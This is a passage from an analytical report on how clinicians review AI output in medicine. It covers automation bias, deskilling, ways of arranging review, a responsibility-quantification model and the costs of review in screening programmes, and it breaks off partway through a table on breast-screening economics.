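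Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give an example of an error caused by missing information. A discharge-planning algorithm might send a patient who can't walk on level ground home for physiotherapy, although the patient's building has stairs and no lift. A doctor who checks this plan against the same record will probably approve it, but a nurse who asks the patient about their home will probably learn about the stairs and not approve it.

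Time pressure and a heavy workload make reviewers less watchful. Janhonen and colleagues argue that even a tool its vendor calls decision support has replaced the clinician's decision if nobody could assess the reasons for its recommendation in a reasonable amount of clinical time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. So reviewers are probably least likely to catch errors in the outputs that most need checking.

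The same paper reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. A hospital that gives the checking to its least expensive staff to protect its savings may therefore weaken the check. According to Strong and colleagues, these staff often benefit most from correct AI advice. A department's juniors could therefore become more accurate on average while getting worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

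Formal authority to override the AI isn't enough if overriding it is a nuisance. If a doctor can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, she will accept some recommendations she doubts when she is tired.

The last condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. At PRAIM's rate of one cancer in about 7,700 tagged mammograms, a radiologist who spent 16 seconds on each would confirm tags for about 34 hours between cancers. Operators in such jobs tend to assume that the system is running smoothly and stop looking for problems, which Janhonen and colleagues call automation complacency. They describe it as partly "learned carelessness", which expertise does not protect against.

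Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias leads them to accept output they should have rejected, which lowers c in the formula. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject correct advice because it comes from a machine, raises w. According to epocrates, this aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. The same clinician can show both. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which clinicians accepted incorrect recommendations, and others in which they lost trust in the system after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was performing as well as expected.

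### When the advice is wrong

The most direct way to study automation bias is to give clinicians wrong advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave one group the original recommendations and the other a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

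Physicians scored an average of 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If scores in those three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the other cases. Physicians did not have to use the advice, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

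Automation bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The wrong advice misled some physicians, but others may have lacked the help that correct advice gave the control group. A third group without AI would have shown how much each effect contributed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have an unaided baseline. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. How much harm the wrong advice did in Pakistan remains uncertain.

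Radiologists knew before language models became common that clinicians can miss an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest evidence. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

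That experiment used no real AI, and a product that got 30% of mammograms wrong probably wouldn't stay in use. Like the Pakistani trial, the experiment shows how clinicians respond to an error. It can't show how often real software makes such errors, or how often a colleague or the patient would notice one later.

Clinicians may not realise that AI has misled them. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 crossover study in which AI improved clinicians' accuracy overall, but automation bias was associated with nearly half of the errors they made while using it. In interviews, all the clinicians denied having been misled. A hospital therefore can't rely on asking its reviewers to find out whether they trust AI too much.

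*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some counter-evidence from real care, in a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. The physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the notes would also be hard to tell apart if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, and the result doesn't show what they would do with a plausible mistake.

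### Sound advice that clinicians didn't follow

The best evidence on the opposite problem comes from the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited against Emanuel and colleagues. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics run by Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and shows a red alert if it detects a serious problem.

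In an earlier study at the same company, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025). Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician called Njeri, who says the tool helped her notice a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

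The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers graded the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which affected 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the control group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that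 the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one additional failure per 1,000 patients, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

The effect may have been weak partly because officers often didn't follow the tool's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and rated about 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 195 of the 1,000, partly followed 573 and didn't follow the other 232. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of those, officers hadn't fully followed the advice, since they did so only 195 times overall.

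This looks like the reverse of automation bias, but it doesn't prove that the officers distrusted the machine. They may have been in a hurry, or patients may have been unable to afford the recommended test. The panel may also not have known everything the officers learned from examining the patients.

The trial also had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the officers improved on the tool's advice or made it worse. The officers' notes may have been more appropriate partly because the tool prompted them to write down what they already knew. Most patients recover from common infections whatever the clinic does, so better decisions may change few outcomes within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients.

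### Whether a team does better than either member

Gupta's article in Hindustan Times cites an analysis of 52 studies in which AI raised clinicians' performance by seven percentage points. But only a minority of the clinician-AI teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* attributes the analysis to Liu and colleagues.

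The gain of seven points is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to give its clinicians AI. A hospital deciding whether clinicians should keep checking an AI it already has needs the comparison between the clinician and AI together and the AI alone. In more than half of the teams, at least one member would have done as well or better alone. This result doesn't show which tasks a hospital could leave to AI, because the studies covered different tasks and systems.

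In Strong and colleagues' review, 67 studies of diagnosis compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 can't show whether a clinician's review improves on the AI's own answers. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found that the teams did not consistently outperform the model alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

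*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that tested 50 physicians on written cases. Physicians with access to a language model got a median score of 76%, and those without it got 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, which shows that physicians can have access to good advice and not use it well.

Emanuel and colleagues rely on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses its studies and argues that the average result is pessimistic because the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. This is plausible, because people who never find out when the AI was right can't learn when to overrule it. But feedback is often poor in real clinics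 too. A radiologist who confirms a wrong "normal" tag may find out two years later, or never. The criticism is therefore a stronger reason to give reviewers feedback than to expect ordinary practice to go better than the experiments.

#### MIRA

Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. It questions patients by chat, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. A second language model played the patients, using the histories of real patients at a Boston hospital. Four board-certified physicians worked on the same 311 cases under the same conditions. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for the physicians.

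Ferber and colleagues say that MIRA's recommendations should remain subject to a physician's approval, but nobody in the study reviewed them. Still, the published accuracies and the exact p-value of the statistical test that compares them (0.000287) together imply how often each side was right when the other was wrong:

| | Physicians right | Physicians wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 cases | 48 cases |
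| MIRA wrong | 18 cases | 20 cases |

A reviewer who always knew whether to believe MIRA or the physicians would have raised the accuracy to 93.6%. The physicians were less accurate overall, but they were right in 18 cases that MIRA got wrong. MIRA was right in 48 cases that the physicians got wrong, and neither was right in another 20. Suppose that a reviewer with the physicians' opinions corrected half of the 18 errors and wrongly overruled MIRA in a fifth of the 48 cases. The review would have removed 9 errors and added about 10. Real reviewers would see MIRA's reasoning before deciding, which could make them either better or worse than this.

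The comparison probably favours MIRA. All the patients had one of eight diseases, and the researchers left out people whom the hospital had admitted with a completely different initial diagnosis. A second opinion could have mattered most for these patients, because their symptoms were misleading at first. The simulated patients were also more coherent than many people in an emergency department. The physicians apparently had to select each blood test separately because the system had no ready-made panels, which may help explain why they requested only 28.3% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with MIRA's 51.1%. The records come from a database available to registered researchers, and Ferber and colleagues can't fully rule out that the language model was trained on some of them.

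### How to arrange the review

A hospital can't do much about a reviewer's temperament, but it can decide what she sees and when.

If the clinician judges first, the AI can't influence her initial opinion. Strong and colleagues recommend encouraging clinicians to reason independently before they see the AI's output. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that used this order at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. The researchers had a record of both versions, so they could compare them with the judgement of physicians who saw the same patients and weren't told which version was which.

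With this order, the clinician still does all her usual work, so the AI can improve her decisions but save little of her time. She may also hold on to her first opinion after the AI has correctly contradicted it. This habit, called anchoring, is one of the two most common causes of faulty diagnostic reasoning, according to *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025). Anchoring seems to be more common among experts.

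If the AI judges first, the clinician starts with a draft or a conclusion and can work much faster. Sokol and colleagues object that tools which present ready-made conclusions compete with doctors' judgement and curtail it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance when AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. This arrangement seems safest when the clinician can quickly check the AI's output against another source, such as a list of medicines against the pharmacy's record.

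Liu and colleagues' analysis of 52 studies seems to favour a third order, in which clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment. Teams that worked this way did better than teams in which one side handed the case to the other. But the studies covered different tasks, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if a particular department changed its order of reading. A randomised comparison on the same cases would be much more convincing.

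#### Showing the AI's opinion only when it disagrees

AI Consult runs in the background and marks the officer's work green, yellow or red. The officer still has to think first, and is required to look at the advice only after a red alert. This is probably a good way to avoid showing so many alerts that people learn to dismiss them all. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes both with and without the tool.

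But the officers' response to the red alerts shows that a well-chosen warning isn't enough. The design also doesn't catch errors that the AI misses, and a green mark might make an officer more confident in a wrong diagnosis. The design suits tasks that a clinician will do anyway, and can't replace the first reading of a mammogram.

Janhonen and colleagues mention a related method, AI suppression, which the 2023 crossover study proposed after finding that it reduced clinicians' errors. The difficulty is working out when to suppress the AI, because a system that could reliably recognise its own misleading outputs could correct them or defer the case instead.

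#### Showing the AI's reasoning

Explanations should help reviewers find mistakes, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38, these features improved accuracy or made the output easier to interpret. In 22, some formats added to clinicians' mental effort or led them to rely on the AI too much.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats for GPT-4's advice by giving 101 American radiologists 20 cases with images. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and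 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the ranked list adopted GPT-4's first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 25% to 31% for the other formats. This is surprising, because one would expect a list of alternatives to remind people that the first entry could be wrong. Janhonen and colleagues cite researchers who recommend showing several possible diagnoses to prevent complacency when doctors read heart tracings. Perhaps a list makes radiologists feel that somebody has already considered the alternatives.

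The reasoning itself may not have helped. GPT-4 was correct in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, but when it gave a list of suggestions, the first was correct in only 65%, so the groups got advice of different quality. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The cases were also short descriptions with selected images, and a radiologist with a long worklist may skip reasoning that runs to nearly 200 words per patient.

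#### Inserting known errors

Hospitals could also plant errors often enough to keep reviewers alert. Airport security does something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. A screening programme could add old mammograms with confirmed cancers to the worklist and tag them as normal. If it added one for every 200 genuine examinations, a radiologist who spent 16 seconds on each would see a planted cancer about once an hour instead of waiting 34 hours for a real one. This would add about 0.5% to the radiologist's reading.

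The method is unproven for reviewing clinical AI. The planted cancers would have to resemble those the software misses, because obvious tumours would only teach radiologists to look for obvious tumours. Radiologists who expect more cancers may also recall more healthy women, so a programme would need to track recalls. The system would also have to reveal the test as soon as the radiologist submitted her answer, before anyone acted on it. These problems seem manageable in imaging, where hospitals have archives of old cases with known outcomes. The method is harder to use in general practice, because a doctor can't examine a made-up patient.

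### Whether reviewers lose their skills

All these designs rely on a reviewer who could do the task without the AI. If clinicians stop doing the task themselves, a review that works in its first year may no longer work in its tenth.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

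Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

The study was observational, with no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed during those months could explain the result. Workload is an obvious candidate, because the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors may miss more. The detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, lower than the rate before AI was introduced. AI usually increases detection, so perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or all the examinations had become more hurried.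 The doctors' own skill or attention may also have declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, and kept waiting when it was switched off. A habit like that might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. But it would be just as bad for reviewing AI, since a doctor who waits for the software to point out a growth can't find the ones it misses.

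Later evidence has not settled whether clinicians lose skills. In the studies up to October 2025 that Strong and colleagues reviewed, researchers rarely raised the possibility and never tested it systematically by following clinicians over time. Trainees may never acquire the skills at all. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports experimental evidence that structured help from a language model can improve diagnoses immediately, but that its convenience may lead trainees to trust it too much and come up with fewer hypotheses of their own. Many of the warnings in that literature come from opinion pieces and surveys, so it is unclear how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

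Emanuel and colleagues argue against depending on human supervision because clinicians' skills decline, but this argument holds only if the decline is hard to prevent. The simplest remedy is regular work without AI, for example one day a week. Having clinicians judge each case before they see the AI's answer gives the same practice on every case, but loses most of the time saved. Unaided days lose less time overall, but patients on those days miss whatever benefit the AI offers. In imaging, clinicians can avoid this by practising on archived cases and checking the correct answer immediately, which also gives them the feedback that ordinary work lacks.

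Unaided work also lets a hospital notice a decline, but only if it collects enough cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period. A single doctor working without AI one day a week would take years to reach that number, so a department would have to pool its doctors' results or test each doctor on archived recordings. Nobody yet knows how much unaided practice is enough, so a department that adopts AI now will have to choose an amount and adjust it based on its own results.

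## Measuring how much the clinician contributes to the decision

A hospital that pays clinicians to review an AI system's output needs to know whether the review changes what happens to patients. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They calculate the share of the variation in final actions that the automation does not explain. They call this share the human's causal responsibility, which here means only how much the person influences outcomes, not accountability or liability. Their main example is autonomous weapons, but the model can apply to any decision that people and machines share.

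### Entropy and the formula

The model relies on entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If a clinician treats half of all patients, guessing whether a particular patient gets treatment is like guessing a coin toss. The entropy is then 1 bit, the maximum for two possible outcomes. If the clinician treats everyone, there is nothing to guess and the entropy is 0. The general formula multiplies the probability p of each outcome by log₂(1/p), which is larger for rarer outcomes, and adds up the results:

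H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

For a clinician who treats 98% of patients, this gives 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 5.64, or about 0.14 bits.

Let Y be the AI's recommendation and Z the final action. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final action before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. When there are two choices and the clinician has the final say, the score is:

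Causal responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Suppose an AI system recommends treatment in half of cases. A clinician who always follows it scores 0, because its recommendations perfectly predict her decisions. If she departs from it at random in 2% of cases, 0.14 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about her decision remains, so she scores 0.14. If she does so in 10% of cases, she scores 0.47. She scores 1 if her decisions are statistically unrelated to the recommendations, as they would be if she ignored the AI and tossed a coin. A clinician who reversed every recommendation would also score 0, because the recommendations would still perfectly predict her decisions.

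### Why a higher score isn't better

Suppose the AI makes 10,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, equally often in each direction. The table compares six invented clinicians who review them.

| What the clinician does | AI errors corrected | New errors | Errors remaining | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Reviews carefully | 80 | 20 | 40 | 0.08 |
| Overrides 2% at random | 2 | 198 | 296 | 0.14 |
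| Overrides 10% at random | 10 | 990 | 1,080 | 0.47 |
| Never looks at the AI's output and is right 90% of the time | 90 | 990 | 1,000 | 0.49 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 | 1 |

The careful reviewer gets the best results but scores only 0.08. If the AI had made just 10 errors and she had corrected them all without adding any, she would have scored about 0.01. Random overrides raise the score without helping anyone, so a hospital that required its reviewers to reach a minimum score would encourage bad medical decisions.

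The clinician who never looks at the AI's output makes every decision herself but scores only 0.49, because she and the AI are both usually right and therefore usually agree. The formula can't distinguish independent agreement from obedience. This is consistent with Douer and Meyer's definition, which covers only the human's unique contribution, but it means the score doesn't measure what share of the work or the thinking the clinician did.

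Scores from different departments aren't comparable either, because the score depends on how often the AI recommends treatment. A clinician who overrode 2% of recommendations at random would score 0.14 if the AI recommended treatment in half of cases, but 0.39 if it did so in 5%. The score is meaningless for a group of cases with the same recommendation, such as mammograms that software has tagged as normal. The recommendation can't explain any variation in decisions within that group, so a radiologist who overrode one tag in 10,000 would score 1.

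The score is more useful for predicting how much a reviewer could contribute. Douer and Meyer calculated it for a perfectly rational person who combines her own observations with the system's output. They used "sensitivity" to mean how well the person or the system distinguishes real targets from false ones, measured by how far apart the two kinds look on average, relative to their spread. This differs from the sensitivity reported for screening programmes. The person's score falls as the system's sensitivity rises, and in their example it is below 0.2 when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the person. In a hospital where this is the case, even a conscientious reviewer is unlikely to change many decisions.

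The model also gives the same score to a person who must approve each action and one who can only veto it, if they reach the same final decisions. But a busy clinician might let an action go ahead that she wouldn't have approved. The score would reflect this only if the hospital calculated it from her actual decisions.

### What people did and how responsible they felt

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared calculated, observed and felt responsibility in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students acted as factory quality inspectors and judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green signal showed an automated system's classification of the item. The heights of defective and intact items overlapped, a little for half of the students and a lot for the other half. Each student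 worked with two systems, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69%.

| Students' own ability | System | Calculated for a rational person | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap was for students with low ability who used the more accurate system. They overestimated their own ability and gave the system's signal too little weight. Their sensitivity with the system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to follow the signal every time.

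The second experiment, with 30 other students, repeated this combination and found almost the same observed responsibility, 43%. The students also used a system with the same underlying ability but a much more cautious threshold. It flagged 99.6% of defective items, but also 65% of intact ones. The calculated responsibility rose to 73%, and the observed responsibility to 85%. Medical software tuned to miss almost nothing could have a similar effect, because clinicians would have to sort out many false alarms. This would raise their responsibility score even though the software had become less helpful to them.

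Calculated and observed responsibility had a correlation of 0.98 across the six group averages. This overstates how closely they matched, because a correlation only shows that two numbers rise and fall together. Students with low ability still had almost four times as much influence over the more accurate system's decisions as they should have had.

The students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. Those with low ability gave themselves an average of 2.5 with the more accurate system and 4.3 with the less accurate one. These ratings followed the observed values closely but depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on how much they actually contributed. A clinician who believes the software is excellent may therefore feel that little depends on her. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*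 starts from a related concern, that sharing responsibility among many parties makes clinicians feel less accountable and less inclined to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

The participants were mostly engineering students who did a simple task and learned immediately whether they were right. Clinicians have more training, more to lose and much slower feedback, so the percentages probably don't apply to them. But the finding that people can interfere too much with a system that performs better than they do fits the studies in which clinicians failed to benefit from good advice.

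People who judge the decision-maker from outside make a different mistake. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) describes an experiment in which one student in each of 30 pairs did the inspection task while the other watched. The students doing the task tended to blame bad outcomes on the system rather than on their own limitations. The observers didn't sufficiently consider the system's capabilities when judging their partners' responsibility. Douer and Meyer had previously found that managers of a factory control room also held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. The head of a radiology department might make the same mistake after a missed cancer, which is one reason to check the evidence of a reviewer's influence before deciding whom to blame.

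### Judging a single decision

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single decisions, because an average over thousands of cases can't show what a clinician contributed to one bad outcome. The first is the person's share of the information behind the decision. The second is how reasonable the action was given that information.

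In a medical version of their numerical example, the clinician receives an alert from a system that estimates the probability of a disease at 72%. Based on the clinician's examination alone, it would be 1%. Combining both sources correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the clinician's estimate than to the system's, and her share of the information under the formula is 79%. Given the values the example assigns to each outcome, withholding treatment is reasonable. It remains reasonable if the patient turns out to be ill, as 8% of such patients will, so the measure can separate poor decisions from reasonable ones that happen to turn out badly.

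The rating for reasonableness compares the exponentials of the expected benefits, so it depends on the units used to measure them. In the example, treating the patient gets a rating of almost 0. Dividing every cost and benefit by ten would keep their proportions the same but raise the rating to 0.2. The rating also takes the clinician's information as given. A doctor who never opened the scan could get a perfect rating for following an accurate AI system, though her share of the information would be 0. Hospitals also can rarely determine what probability a clinician's own observations supported.

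### Using the model in medicine

No published work seems to apply the model to clinicians' decisions. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the model on human operators, describes its analysis as a first step towards measuring responsibility in real life.

Utah's results for Doctronic's prescription renewals show what a medical application might look like. Physicians disagreed with 9% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. If the physicians' judgement decided every case, they would score about 0.7. Their disagreements show that they weren't approving everything automatically, but the score would be the same whether they were right in all of them or in none.

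The calculation also assumes that neither the software nor the physicians change during the period. A software update, a tired reviewer or a new guideline would break this assumption, so a hospital would have to calculate the score separately for each stable period. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, by Saad and Meyer, presents a version for decisions in which the circumstances change over time.

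### Measures a hospital could add

To judge the quality of review, a hospital has to know who was right when the clinician and the AI disagreed, and how many errors the clinician missed. The best single measure is probably the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch, because the hospital knows the correct answers in advance and can directly estimate how often reviewers correct the AI when it is wrong.

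A radiologist's detection rate for planted cancers is imprecise when she has seen only a few. If she catches 40 of 50, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. With one planted cancer for every 200 genuine examinations, she would have to read 10,000 genuine ones to encounter 50. A department can pool its results and get a useful estimate fairly quickly, but it should be slow to rank individual radiologists.

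A clinician who overrode every recommendation would catch every planted error, so the hospital also needs to know what share of overrides were correct. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the review improves decisions only when more than half of the overrides are correct. A smaller share is enough if the AI's errors do more harm than mistaken overrides.

This share depends on the AI's error rate as well as the reviewer's skill. The doctor in the earlier example, who removed 5 errors and added about 100, was right in only about 5% of her overrides. With the same skill, she would have been right in about 85% of them if the AI had been wrong in 10% of cases instead of 0.1%. A low share is therefore a reason to reconsider the review before criticising the doctor's performance.

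In imaging, follow-up tests can often show whether an override was correct. For treatment decisions, the hospital could ask independent physicians to compare the clinician's choice with the AI's, without telling them which is which. It should count overrides that follow a patient's wishes separately, because they aren't necessarily mistakes. A short menu of reasons would be enough to record this, and would discourage overrides less than a compulsory written explanation.

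None of this distinguishes a clinician who agrees with the AI from one who merely goes along with it. For a random 5% of cases, the hospital could hide the AI's output until the clinician has recorded her own opinion. It could then count how often she changes her mind after seeing the output, and check whether the change is for the better. This takes extra time in only one case in 20.

Time per review is the cheapest measure, since many systems already record when a clinician opens and closes a case. A doctor who approves a complicated prescription in two seconds can't have checked it properly, but a two-minute review isn't necessarily careful, because the doctor may have been answering the phone. The hospital should look at the whole range of times, because the average can be acceptable even when many approvals took only a second or two.

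The time clinicians spend on each case is more informative when the hospital also measures how often they catch planted errors. If radiologists catch 80% of planted cancers when they spend at least 20 seconds on an examination and 40% when they spend less, the department has a good reason to give them at least 20 seconds. But if managers impose a minimum time, clinicians can meet it by leaving the screen open, so the hospital should use the figures to find workloads that are too heavy, not to grade its staff.

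## What review costs and how much saving remains

Slower reviews, planted errors and audits all cost money. A hospital can pay for them out of what the AI saves, if it saves enough. The net saving per case is:

Net saving = c(t₀ − q·t) − a − e·L

- c is the cost of one minute of a clinician's time.
- t₀ is the number of minutes a clinician would spend on the case without AI.
- q is the share of cases that a clinician reviews.
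- t is the average length of a review in minutes, including the time it takes to settle disagreements with the AI.
- a is what the AI costs per case, including the licence, computing, training, monitoring and audits.
- e is the number of harmful errors per case that the new arrangement adds to those of the old one. It is negative if the new arrangement prevents more errors than it causes.
- L is the average loss from one such error, including the harm to the patient and the cost of further treatment.

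Suppose a clinician's minute costs $3, a case takes 10 minutes without AI, the AI costs $6 per case, and errors do not increase.

| Arrangement | Average review time per case (q·t) | Net saving per case |
|---|---|---|
| Review every case for 4 minutes | 4 minutes | $12 |
| Review every case for 8 minutes | 8 minutes | $0 |
| Review a quarter of cases for 8 minutes | 2 minutes | $18 |

The $6 would otherwise pay for two minutes of a clinician's time, so the hospital saves money only if reviews average less than 8 minutes per case. Reviewing a quarter of cases saves the most and still allows eight minutes for each reviewed case, twice as long as the four-minute check. But those cases will probably be the difficult ones. If they take 20 minutes each, the saving falls to $9, less than the hospital would save by checking every case for four minutes.

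Errors can also cancel the advantage. Suppose a harmful error costs $50,000, and reviewing only a quarter of cases lets through errors that the four-minute check would have caught. The $6 advantage disappears at 1.2 added errors per 10,000 cases, and the whole $18 saving disappears at 3.6. Physicians would have to check about 25,000 cases without finding an added error to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1.2 per 10,000, by the calculation used for Doctronic's renewals. If an error costs only $500, because at worst it leads to a repeated test, the advantage disappears at 120 added errors per 10,000 cases.

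### Diabetic eye screening

An early comparison found that some human review can be cheaper than none. Diabetes can damage the retina, so screening programmes photograph patients' eyes to find those who need treatment. *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of reading the photographs in Singapore: having human graders read them all, having software read them all, or having software filter them first and human graders read the abnormal ones.

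According to *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening*, a review, screening one patient for a year cost $77 with human graders, $66 with full automation and $62 with partial automation. Partial automation cost less than full automation because the graders cost less than the needless appointments they prevented. Another review, *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, reports a sensitivity of 89.9% for all three methods, but a specificity of 81.8% for the software alone and 99.6% for the software with human graders. Of 1,000 people who didn't need a referral, the software alone would therefore have referred 182, and the combination four.

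This was a cost-minimisation analysis, which compares only costs and assumes equal health results. The difference between $62 and $66 is also small enough that software with fewer false alarms could reverse it.

### Breast screening

Four newer studies simulate the lives of women who have breast screening with and without AI. They predict costs from trial results, registers and prices, so the savings they report are estimates rather than savings recorded by a hospital.

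Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, 2025) modelled the software from the MASAI trial, with a second reader for the riskiest 30% of examinations. Hill and Roadevin (*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, 2026) modelled three arrangements for the British programme. Goh, Lim and colleagues (*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, 2026) compared AI alone with AI plus a radiologist. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) examined adding AI to ordinary reading in the United States.

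The table shows the lifetime difference per woman, compared with reading without AI. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year in full health, or a longer time in poorer health.

| Country | Arrangement | Change in cost | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | One reader plus AI, and a second reader for the riskiest 30% | −€59 | 0.0108 |
| UK | One reader plus AI | −£31 | 0.00019 |
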